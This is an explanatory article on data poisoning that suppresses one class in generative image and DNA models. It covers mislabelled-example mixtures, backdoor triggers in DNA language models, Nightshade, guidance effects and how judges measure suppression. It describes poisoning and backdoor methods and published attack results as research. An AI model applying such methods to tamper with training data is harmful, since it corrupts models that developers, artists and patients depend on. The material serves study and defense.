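# Data poisoning that suppresses a class in generative models, and how the effect is measured

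## What does it mean for poisoned data to suppress a class?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text, DNA sequences or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with those examples to change what the model does later. An attacker may target a single class of content, so that a model trained on the poisoned data can no longer produce or recognise dogs, for example, but otherwise looks normal. A class here is any kind of content that a person can ask a model to produce or identify, such as an animal, a painting style like cubism, the handwritten digit 8 or a functional element in DNA. Papers on text-to-image models usually call this a "concept".

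Suppose a model draws pictures from short text prompts, and somebody has slipped pictures of cats, captioned "a photo of a dog", into its training data. If the poison takes hold, people who type "dog" get cats and people who type "car" notice nothing. Dog is then the target class, the one the attacker wants to suppress, and cat is the replacement class. Suppression is a fall, caused by the poison, in how often the model produces or recognises the target class when it should. (The words "caused by the poison" matter, since a perfectly healthy model also botches a dog now and then.)

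### What a model learns from a label

During training, a generative model fits a probability distribution to its examples, so it produces common kinds of picture often and rare kinds rarely. If the examples have labels or captions, the model can fit a separate distribution for each one. Conditioning means giving the model a label or prompt, such as "dog", so that its output comes from the distribution for dogs rather than from the one for all pictures. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that many applications depend on conditioning.

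A class label is just an index number. A model learns to associate label 5 with dogs only from the training pictures that carry that label, so poisoned data can change what the model generates for it. Captions are a little different because a text-to-image model converts the prompt into numbers with a text encoder. The encoder has often been trained on other data already, so it contains some information about the word "dog".

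Three families of model come up repeatedly in this research. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other: a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator scores how real each picture looks. In a conditional GAN both networks also receive the label, and the discriminator's score then depends on whether the picture suits it. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, use a version in which the score for picture $x$ and label $y$ is

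$$D(x,y) = h(x)^{\top} e(y) + b(x).$$

The first term measures how well the picture's features $h(x)$ line up with a learned vector $e(y)$ for the label, and the second depends only on the picture.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, coarse structure first and fine detail later. To train one, developers add noise to real pictures and have a network learn to undo the damage. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the network in training only ever receives noise on top of real data; noise with nothing underneath comes in at generation. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, write the quantity that training minimises as

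$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went into the picture, $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The caption is an input to the estimate. A wrong caption therefore changes what the network learns to do under that caption.

An autoregressive model builds a sequence one token at a time, predicting each token from those before it. Chatbots work this way, using fragments of words as tokens, and so do many DNA models. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) experimented on two such DNA models in *Poisoning the Genome*: a small version of Evo 2, which treats each DNA letter as a token, and a model from the GENERator family, which takes the letters six at a time. These models condition on the opening stretch of sequence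 instead of a caption. One example of a class is the TATA box, a short motif that helps mark where a cell starts copying a gene.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the powers they require. A data poisoner controls a subset of the training data and can insert or modify examples. Control of the model's parameters and control of the training code are separate powers. The attacker considered here has only the data, and so cannot change the training objective or the number of training steps, edit the finished model directly, or control what users later type.

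This modest set of powers fits how developers collect data, since they scrape much of it from public sources. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) identifies public or weakly curated data as the entry point for poisoned data. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy a lapsed domain on such a list and replace its content. Koilakos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset.

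Published attacks often assume an attacker who can do more than add data. Pan and colleagues compared five earlier poisoning attacks on diffusion models and found that all five altered the training objective as well as the data. Three also altered the sampling process, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. Pan and colleagues' own attack changes only the data. Shah and Ghosh study federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a server averages the results. Their attackers run their own training loops and can give each poisoned example five times the normal weight. An attacker who can only add data would have to submit each example five times to get the same effect, which leaves more poisoned examples to find.

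The amount of poison can be measured in two ways. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them dogs, and an attacker adds 1,000 cats captioned "dog". The dataset-wide poisoning rate is the share of all examples that are poisoned, which here is 1,000 in 11,000, or about 9%. The contamination share, usually written β, is the share of examples with the target class's label that are poisoned, which here is 1,000 in 2,000, or 50%. The gap between the two can be very large for a rare class. Pan and colleagues report the dataset-wide rate, while Shah and Ghosh report a version of β adjusted for the extra weight.

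Mislabelled cats are dirty-label poison, meaning that the caption plainly does not match the picture. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes attacks of this kind as often easy to detect. Clean-label poison looks correctly labelled to a person. For example, the picture shows a dog and the caption reads "dog", but somebody has altered the pixels so that the model learns something else from it. One method is feature collision, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as changing a picture slightly until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a different picture. NIST instead defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks.

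Neither carries over neatly to DNA. "Plainly mismatched" applies only when a person can see the mismatch. A reader may spot a corrupted paragraph, but Koilakos and colleagues observe that an altered genomic sequence is largely indistinguishable from a legitimate one without a targeted computational check.

### Four ways to lose a class

"The model lost dogs" can describe at least four results. Papers often merge them, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

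The simplest form of suppression is replacement, in which prompts for dogs produce cats. Shah and Ghosh aim for this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by having malicious participants relabel their cat images as dogs while leaving the other classes alone. To measure replacement, an experimenter needs a classifier, another model or a person to judge whether each output shows the target class. The judge should also record what appeared instead.

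A model may also still draw dogs, but draw them badly. An experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how easily this is confused with replacement. They stamped a small pattern onto pictures from other classes, captioned those pictures "A photo of a garbage truck", and trained a model on the resulting dataset, with a dataset-wide poisoning rate of 10%. Of 1,000 images the model then generated for the garbage-truck prompt, 54% didn't match the prompt and carried the pattern, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26.1% were normal. A classifier that only separates trucks from non-trucks would count the 19.4% as normal, while a detector that only looks for the pattern would group them with the 54%. Detecting bad drawing therefore requires a measure of quality within the class, separate from a check that the class is present.

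Dogs might also disappear from unprompted samples, since diffusion models can generate from noise with no guidance, as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) explains. This effect can be measured by comparing the share of dogs in a large unprompted sample with the share from an unpoisoned model. Poisoning that causes replacement may not reduce this share. For example, relabelling cats as dogs changes no pictures, so a model that trains on the pictures without their labels gets the same data as before and should not produce fewer dogs.

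Counting how often each feature appears can miss a change in which features appear together. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, study an attack that makes this kind of change and leaves the frequency of each feature alone. Suppose half of a model's outputs show dogs, half are outdoor scenes, and the two are independent, so that each of the four combinations makes up 25%. If an attack cuts "dog outdoors" and "no dog, indoors" to 5% each and raises the other two combinations to 45% each, dogs still appear in 50% of the outputs, and so do outdoor scenes. Whether the drop in "dog outdoors" counts as suppression depends on whether the target class was "dog" or "dog outdoors", so an experimenter has to define the class before counting.

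Finally, a model may no longer recognise the class. People use generative models to identify things as well as to make them, either by asking the model directly or by training a small classifier on its internal representations. Koilakos and colleagues trained such a classifier on Evo 2's representations to tell harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to cancer risk. When they corrupted labels in the classifier's training data for one region of the gene, its AUROC for BRCA1 variants (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) dropped from 0.849 to 0.415. They had frozen Evo 2 itself, so what it could generate did not change, and testing generation would not have revealed the problem. Recognition therefore has to be tested separately, on real examples of the class that were not in the training data.

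### Backdoors, general damage, omission and erasure

Suppression differs from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a patch of pixels. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control over inputs at the time of use as well as over training data, and that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation. Suppression affects ordinary requests, so everyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog would get a cat.

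The distinction between a backdoor and the suppression of a class is less clear in the DNA experiments. Koilakos and colleagues planted three triggers. One was a nullomer, a short sequence that occurs in none of the training genomes, which makes it a backdoor on any definition. The other two, the TATA box and the binding site of a protein called CTCF, occur in real genomes. After either motif, the poisoned Evo 2 model generated only adenine, one of the four DNA letters. Koilakos and colleagues reasonably call all three backdoors, but a biologist who wanted a plausible sequence after a TATA box would see the result as the loss of a class.

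Class suppression also differs from general damage. NIST uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade a model on everything, which ordinary performance metrics usually reveal. If a model generates dogs, cars and boats all badly, it has not lost dogs in particular. General damage can also occur without an attacker. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from model collapse, the decline that can occur when generative models train on their own synthetic output. NIST's closest category to class suppression is probably subpopulation poisoning, an attack on predictive models that targets every member of a group and leaves the rest alone. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models of biological sequences can pick up unwanted behaviour without declining broadly,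 so a good overall score does not rule out class suppression.

A developer can also leave dogs out of the training data, sometimes as a safeguard. Poisoning differs because it adds wrong examples, here the cats, which compete with genuine dogs that may all still be in the dataset.

Erasing a class after training is called machine unlearning. NIST defines it as selectively removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for instance to get rid of an unwanted capability. This requires access to the model, which an attacker who controls only the training data lacks.

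### Who would want the effect

A saboteur is the obvious example of someone who might suppress a class. Koilakos and colleagues worry about a clinical model that systematically misreads dangerous variants in a few chosen genes. This error could harm patients, yet it would barely show in an average over all genes.

Some artists want a similar effect for defensive reasons. Nightshade is a tool that alters images before their owners post them. The idea is that if pictures scraped without permission can ruin a model's ability to generate a style or subject, scraping becomes riskier and paying for a licence becomes more attractive.

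Developers might also poison their own training data deliberately, though this case is more speculative. Some of them want models that lack a hazardous class of knowledge, and NIST already lists removing unwanted capabilities among the uses of unlearning, so poisoning is a conceivable way to get the same result. A developer who tried it would have far more power than the attacker described above, and could choose every example in the dataset.

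## How do mislabelled examples displace a class inside the model?

Suppose a training set contains $n$ pictures captioned "dog" that show dogs and $m$ that show cats. If a model fits this data perfectly, the chance that a prompt for a dog produces a cat is

$$\beta = \frac{m}{n+m},$$

which is the contamination share. With 1,000 of each, half of the "dogs" come out as cats. Put in terms of distributions, the model learns

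$$\tilde{P}_{\text{dog}} = (1-\beta)\,P_{\text{dog}} + \beta\,P_{\text{cat}},$$

where $P_{\text{dog}}$ and $P_{\text{cat}}$ are the distributions of genuine dog and cat pictures. Shah and Ghosh build their analysis of GANs on the same equation.

This mixture rule is only a starting point. It predicts that damage depends only on the ratio of mislabelled to correct examples, so 100 cats labelled as dogs among 100 real dogs do as much damage as a million among a million. It also predicts that even a few mislabelled examples do some harm, and that the class never disappears completely while correct examples remain. Under this rule, an attacker would need 9,000 mislabelled cats to make 90% of the outputs wrong in a dataset with 1,000 real dogs.

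### Why training produces a mixture

The diffusion training loss, the squared error in the network's estimate of the noise, splits into a separate problem for each label, as *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) shows. Pictures of cars have no bearing on the problem for "dog", which is why β should predict the outcome better than the dataset-wide poisoning rate. (A real network uses mostly the same parameters for every label, so the separation is never complete.)

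Many different training pictures, each with different noise on top, could have produced a given noisy picture $x_t$. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those noises, weighted by how likely each one is. Sorting the pictures captioned "dog" by what they really show gives

$$\epsilon^{*}(x_t) = (1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{dog}}(x_t) + w\,\epsilon_{\text{cat}}(x_t),$$

$$w = \frac{\beta\,p_t(x_t \mid \text{cat})}{(1-\beta)\,p_t(x_t \mid \text{dog}) + \beta\,p_t(x_t \mid \text{cat})}.$$

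Here $\epsilon_{\text{dog}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{cat}}$ are the best estimates for dogs alone and cats alone, $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy pictures at step $t$, and $w$ is the probability that this noisy picture started out as a cat. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent result for any number of classes.

Although the model averages a dog estimate and a cat estimate, each finished picture shows one animal or the other, because $w$ changes as the noise comes off. Near the start of generation, the picture is almost pure noise and could become either animal, so $w$ is close to β. Once a cat's outline has emerged, $w$ is close to 1 and the dog estimate contributes almost nothing. Over many pictures, the share of cats is β. Na and colleagues illustrate the change in $w$ with two clusters of points and a label that is right 80% of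 the time. At high noise the weights are about 0.8 and 0.2 almost everywhere, and at low noise they are close to 0 or 1.

GANs produce the same result through a different mechanism. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* that, with the usual losses and large enough networks, the best possible generator reproduces whatever distribution the corrupted labels define.

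### The same poison in a model without labels

A model that generates without a label fits the distribution of all the pictures together. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) writes it as a sum over classes,

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, p(x \mid k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the data. Poison can only dilute a class here. Adding 1,000 cats to a set of 10,000 pictures that includes 1,000 dogs lowers the share of dogs from 10% to 9.1%. Halving it would take 10,000 extra pictures, whereas 1,000 mislabelled cats are enough to halve the rate of correct dogs in the conditional model.

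Relabelling existing pictures does not even dilute the class, and an experiment by Na and colleagues comes close to confirming this. They gave 40% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 a random wrong label and trained a standard conditional diffusion model on the result. The model still produced roughly the right collection of pictures, but under the wrong labels. They scored it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Over all images regardless of label, the FID rose only from 1.92 with clean labels to 2.07. Calculated separately for each class and then averaged, it rose from 10.23 to 30.45.

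### How well the rule predicts real errors

Thekumparampil and colleagues provide the most direct numerical check of the rule. They randomly changed labels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained an ordinary conditional GAN on the result. The ten classes are about equal in size and each wrong label was equally likely, so β for every digit equals the overall error rate. They then used a classifier with 99.2% accuracy to identify 10,000 generated digits. With 20%, 50% and 80% of the labels wrong, the generated digit matched the request 76.5%, 47.5% and 19.2% of the time, compared with the 80%, 50% and 20% that the rule predicts. At all ten noise levels they tested, the result was below the prediction, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

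The rule did worse on CIFAR-10. Even with clean labels, only 75.1% of the GAN's pictures matched the request. If wrong labels had reduced this share in proportion, it would have fallen to about 60% with 20% noise and about 45% with 40% noise. It actually fell to 50.7% and 34.0%. The judge was less accurate here (92.3%) and scored only 1,000 pictures per model, but that is not enough to explain gaps of around ten points. The wrong labels seem to have made the classes harder to learn as well as mixing them up.

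Diffusion models show similar signs. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, argue that when pictures from many classes share a label, the network has difficulty learning distinguishing features early in training. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the overall FID of a standard model rose to 5.84 when 80% of the labels were wrong. The pictures were unchanged, so a model that fitted the mixture perfectly would have kept its original score.

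A dataset with many wrong labels can still contain enough information to learn the right classes. In *DELTA*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. A version that learned directly from those labels had a class-wise FID of 29.84. Another version, which inferred the true labels during training, reached 13.85, compared with 9.83 for a model trained on clean labels. The displacement therefore comes partly from the training loss, which is computed as if every label were correct. It is less clear whether the remedy would work against an attacker, because its theory assumes that labelling errors depend only on a picture's class, and an attacker can choose individual pictures.

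### Garbage trucks and a small square

Random label errors affect every class, whereas the garbage-truck experiment by Pan and colleagues is closer to an attack on a single class. In 2023 they further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. They marked the mislabelled pictures with a small black-and-white square.

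Their dataset-wide rate of 10% sounds modest, but garbage trucks themselves make up only about 10% of the dataset. If the poison is 10% of all the pictures, as the paper's main definition has it, then β is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10), or 50%. The appendix instead describes poisoning 10% of the pictures outside the target class and gives a formula for the contamination share:

$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt} + N_t},$$

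where $p$ is the poisoning rate, $N_t$ the number of target-class pictures and $N_{nt}$ the number of others. With ten equal classes this comes to 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

Of the generated pictures, 54% showed the wrong class with the square, and another 0.5% showed the wrong class without it. The total wrong-class share of 54.5% was somewhat above either value of β. Sampling error on 1,000 pictures is about three percentage points either way, so the excess is probably real for this model, though a second training run might give a different figure.

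Pan and colleagues also report results at a 5% rate and results for Caltech15, which has fifteen classes of 200 pictures each. The target class in Caltech15 was binoculars. The β column below follows the formula in the appendix.

| Dataset | Dataset-wide rate | β | Wrong class, with mark | Right class, with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
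| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The rule roughly predicts the size of the effect. Its prediction is close for ImageNette at 5% and about 11 points too low for Caltech15 at both rates.

The mixture prediction fails completely on the last column, marked trucks. A perfect mixture would contain none, because no genuine truck in the training data carried the square. Yet 19.4% of the generated pictures were marked trucks, about 43% of all the trucks the model drew. The model had apparently learned to associate the square and the vehicle with the caption separately, and it combined them freely. In total, 73.4% of the generated pictures carried the square, compared with about 47% of the training pictures under that caption. Pan and colleagues call this excess "trigger amplification".

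### Is there a phase transition?

Pan and colleagues also describe a "phase transition" as the poisoning rate increases. When 1% of the whole dataset is poisoned, most of the generated pictures with the square show trucks. From about 5% upwards, most show something else.

The numbers can be explained without the sudden change in how the model behaves that the term suggests. For ImageNette, dataset-wide rates of 1%, 5% and 10% correspond to β of about 8%, 31% and 47%. Under the mixture rule, wrong-class pictures should therefore increase steeply but smoothly. With so few rates tested, it would be hard to tell such an increase from a jump.

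According to the paper, marked pictures of the right class also become rarer as the poisoning rate rises. The table shows this for binoculars, but the share of marked trucks went up between 5% and 10%. If unmarked wrong-class pictures were as rare in the binocular test as in the truck test, about 80% of the binoculars that the model drew carried the mark at both rates. In that case, marked binoculars became rarer only because the model drew fewer binoculars overall.

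Two variations on the experiment help separate the effect of the wrong captions from that of the mark. When Pan and colleagues relabelled pictures without adding a square, the model still drew the wrong things for the truck prompt, so displacement does not depend on the mark. When they used clean-label poison, which leaves the captions correct, the mark appeared in the generated pictures, but every picture matched its prompt. The wrong captions therefore caused the displacement in these tests. The clean-label result is weak evidence that other clean-label attacks would fail to displace a class, because the pixel changes in this one were designed to confuse image classifiers and had little effect on a diffusion model.

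### What guidance does to the mixture

All of the figures in the table come from pictures generated with a guidance weight of 5. Classifier-free guidance is a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. During training, developers drop the caption at random, so that the network learns to estimate the noise both with and without it. During generation, the sampler takes the difference between the two estimates and exaggerates it. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that this aims at, for caption $c$ and weight $\gamma$, as

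$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain conditional model, which the mixture rule describes. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is proportional to $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that a picture like $x$ has this caption. Higher weights therefore favour pictures for which this probability is high.

Guidance can weaken the effect of mislabelled examples. Suppose the training set has 1,000 dogs captioned "dog", 1,000 cats captioned "cat" and 1,000 cats captioned "dog". Because only half the cat pictures have the caption "dog", while all the dog pictures do, a guidance weight of 5 cuts the odds of getting a cat for a dog prompt by a factor of $2^4 = 16$. The share of cats drops from 50% to about 6%. But if every picture with a square is captioned "garbage truck", a church with a square implies that caption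 as strongly as a real truck does, so guidance doesn't change the ratio of marked churches to trucks.

Pan and colleagues, however, still got wrong-class pictures when they ran their relabelling test at a guidance weight of 5. Theoretical work on prompts that cover several distinct clusters of pictures, or modes, suggests one reason. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance speeds up the pull towards dominant modes, but some starting points still lead to weaker modes at any weight. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also concludes that guidance concentrates the samples without eliminating all the distinct modes.

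Pan and colleagues tested guidance weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10 with marked poison. Stronger guidance made the amplification worse, especially at the 10% rate, but the weight mattered less than the amount of poison. The increase in amplification exceeds what the formula predicts for a perfect mixture. This would make sense if the model treats the square as a separate feature of the caption, since guidance exaggerates whatever sets a prompt's pictures apart from the rest.

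### Other reasons the rule can fail

The rule holds only if the $n$ "correct" examples are correct. Na and colleagues cite a label accuracy of only 61.54% for Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from websites. If an attacker brought β to 10% for one class in such a dataset, a perfectly fitted model would go from about 61.5% correct to 55.4%. The poison would have caused a fall of about six points, but anyone who compared the result with a perfect model would attribute a fall of 45 points to the poison.

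A perfect fit also depends only on the number of wrong examples, not on how similar they are to each other. In practice, repetition may make the poison more effective. When Pan and colleagues placed it on pictures that appeared more than once in the training set, the share of marked wrong-class pictures rose in all four settings in the table, by 0.5 to 4 points. These differences are small, and some could be due to chance.

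Earlier training also complicates the count. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a vast number of captioned pictures, presumably including some garbage trucks, and Pan and colleagues left its text encoder unchanged. The wrong-class share came out above β, although the earlier training might have been expected to protect the class and keep the share below β. Evidently, 50 passes through the poisoned dataset were enough to outweigh that training. Pan and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on the same pictures, which would have shown how much the earlier training mattered.

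The rule also leaves out the order of the data and the length of training, although both can matter. If a developer trains a model in stages, the last stage has more influence than its share of the examples, so poison in that stage may have a larger effect than expected from β. Stopping training early may make the effect smaller, because neural networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones. Chen and colleagues rely on this tendency. Wu and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with it when they used their diffusion models as classifiers during training. The accuracy of the version that learned directly from wrong labels rose at first and then declined. Longer training doesn't always strengthen the poison's effect, however, and Pan and colleagues found that going beyond 50 passes did not do so on Stable Diffusion.

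The same trained model can give different results with a different sampler. On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues switched to a sampler that adds more randomness during generation and reported a 17.1% decrease in pictures that both showed the wrong class and carried the mark. They suggest that the extra randomness makes it harder for the model to reproduce the mark.

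## How is failure to generate the class measured?

The usual test prompts the poisoned model for the target class many times and counts the pictures that do not show it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, the paper behind the tool of that name, prompted their models with "a photo of" an object or "a painting in" a style. They generated 1,000 images, varying the random seed (the number that sets the starting noise), and had a judge label every one. The attack success rate is the share that the judge does not label as the target class:

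$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i) = c\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ images, $J(x_i)$ is the judge's label, $c$ is the target class, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading because an unattacked model also scores above zero. Shan and colleagues reported a rate of under 8% for their four unpoisoned models. Some of those failures are bad images, and some may be the judge's mistakes.

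A single prompt tests only one phrasing. *TILDE* (2026), a study of how to erase a class from a finished model, uses 20 prompts for each class and eight images for each prompt. The test prompts do not appear in training and are meant to describe a clearly visible subject in varied scenes. Both precautions make sense for poisoning too. If a test prompt copies a caption from the poisoned data, a wrong picture may only show that the model memorised that caption. If the prompt is "a dog owner's kitchen", a picture without a dog isn't a failure. The sampler and guidance weight need to stay fixed throughout, since both can change the result.

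### Judging from a fixed list

Shan and colleagues used CLIP as their automatic judge. CLIP is a model, trained on images and their captions, that turns an image or a text into a vector, so that an image and a text that match point in similar directions. To classify an image, an experimenter writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the image's:

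$$J(x) = \arg\max_{k}\; \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_k)\rVert},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders and $t_k$ is the text for class $k$. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trains a classifier on labelled examples of the classes.

*Nightshade* used a list of 91 candidate objects or 30 candidate styles. CLIP picks the closest text on the list, so even an image of nothing recognisable gets a label. Suppose that 1,000 prompts for a dog produce 500 cats, 200 ordinary dogs, 100 dogs with six legs and 200 patches of coloured noise. CLIP will probably label all 300 dogs as dogs. If it gives the noise other labels, the attack success rate is 70%, the same as for a model that drew 700 cats and 300 ordinary dogs. If it labels the noise "dog", the rate is 50%.

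A "none of these" option separates images of noise from images of cats. With CLIP, the experimenter has to set a minimum similarity and tune it on images whose content is known. Adding the option is simpler with a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about an image in words.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows why it is useful to let a judge answer "not relevant". The paper is about stopping models from producing harmful images, and one common judge for this is NudeNet, a nudity detector. When strong guidance reduced an image to noise, NudeNet labelled it safe because no human features remained. The paper's VLM judge can label such images "not relevant", and they then do not count as successes.

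*TILDE* reports an extreme case in which one erasure method removed three painting styles but left the model hardly able to draw anything. A VLM found none of those styles in the images, which would suggest perfect erasure on its own, but the model also produced the right content for only 3% of prompts about related subjects and 1% of general prompts.

The result also depends on how many of a classifier's guesses are counted. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports both how often the right class is the classifier's first choice and how often it is among the top five. The top-five measure can make a class look less suppressed than it is, because a picture of a cat may well have "dog" among its top five labels.

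### People, trained classifiers and VLMs

Human raters are the natural reference, but their answers depend on the question. Shan and colleagues asked 185 people to rate on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described each image. They counted the lowest two ratings as successes for the attack, so a middle rating counted as a failure. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed. A rater could then say that a six-legged dog was a dog but was malformed. Three people judged each image, and they agreed unanimously on the labels 85.1% of the time, so human labels also contain errors.

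A classifier trained to recognize the classes works well when there are few of them and the images are simple, as with the handwritten digits in the previous section. *TILDE* lists three problems with using classifiers on text-to-image models. First, a standard ImageNet classifier covers 1,000 classes, which do not include Van Gogh's style or Pikachu. Second, a style classifier may have learned "Van Gogh" from a dataset whose examples look unlike his real paintings. Third, classifiers trained on photographs do worse on generated images, even when a person can easily see what the images show. *TILDE* therefore asks a VLM a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains the class.

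VLMs agree with people very often on whether an image shows the intended subject, which is the question closest to class suppression. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) compared a VLM with human annotators on this question for 100 images and found 98% agreement. *GenOlympiad* (2026) found 95.3% agreement on 365 pass-or-fail questions about generated images. Agreement depended heavily on how the VLM was asked. On 117 questions that required specific evidence, it was 68.4% when the VLM answered directly and 91.5% when it had to ground its answer in that evidence first. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), three leading VLMs agreed with people about 85% of the time when judging whether an image followed detailed instructions about several reference pictures.

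These figures come from healthy models. A badly poisoned one may produce hybrids and malformed animals, which could be harder to judge.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If only 5% of the images show dogs, a judge that always answers "no dog" agrees with people 95% of the time but never finds a dog. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of whether word order in a prompt affects the layout of the picture, tested four VLMs on the same 2,400 human-labelled outputs. Their κ ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, so it is risky to pick a judge without testing it.

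When a class has nearly disappeared, a few false alarms can make it seem that the model still generates it. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) measured how often image captions mention a person when most human captions do not. Ten of the VLMs it tested had a higher false-alarm rate than its human benchmark of 10.2%. Writing a caption is a different task from answering a yes-or-no question, but a judge that reports the expected object in an ambiguous picture would understate suppression.

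Judges also become less accurate on newer image models. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations to check GenEval, a popular 2023 benchmark that uses an object detector and CLIP. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, GenEval's score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the scores were 75.4% and 93.1%, so an experimenter using GenEval would record about 25% failures where people saw 7%. GenEval also tests colours, counts and positions, so the error for object presence alone may be smaller. VLM judges also agreed less with people on image models released after the judges themselves. Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt reduced the problem.

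### The six-legged dog

Shan and colleagues noticed that some of the "correct" images from their poisoned models were incoherent, such as a dog with six legs. CLIP classified that image as a dog, which is right under a strict definition of presence, but the image is less useful to someone who wanted a picture of a dog. This may partly explain why people in the study generally recorded higher attack success rates than CLIP did.

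Replacing CLIP with a VLM does not necessarily fix this. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to pictures of 68 mammals and asked five leading VLMs to count the legs. The VLMs were right 2.5% of the time and mostly gave the animal's usual number of legs. They made no mistakes in a check on unmodified images of familiar subjects.

Some newer models still have this problem. *BaseRSI* (2026) reports a test on one picture of a five-legged wolf, in which 18 of 21 runs of closed-source models said the wolf had four legs. The other three runs, all of GPT-6.1 Terra, answered five. The VLM that the paper aimed to improve answered four in all ten runs on the ordinary picture, and five in all five runs when it received a more detailed view of the legs. This is only one picture, but the result suggests that a judge should look at enlarged parts of an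 image before deciding whether an animal is well formed.

The weakness extends beyond legs. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a VLM's ratings with human ones and found that they agreed most on relevance to the prompt. The VLM was too lenient on visible defects such as unreadable text. A VLM can therefore judge reasonably well whether dogs are present, but much less reliably whether the model draws them badly.

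### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real dog pictures that it labels as dogs. Specificity, $t$, is the share of other pictures that it labels as something else. If the true share of dogs is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a share of

$$q = s\,\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta).$$

The first term is dogs that the judge recognises and the second is false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

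$$\theta = \frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, for AI judges. With $s = 0.92$, $t = 0.97$ and $q = 0.12$, the true share is 0.09/0.89, or about 10%. The attack success rate is then about 90%, compared with 88% from the raw count.

An uncorrected measurement overstates the effect of a weak attack and understates that of a strong one. With these values, the judge counts too many dogs when the true share is below about 27% and too few when it is above. If the model never drew a dog, the judge would still count about 30 in 1,000 images. If the model drew a dog every time, the judge would count about 920, and the attack success rate would be 8%.

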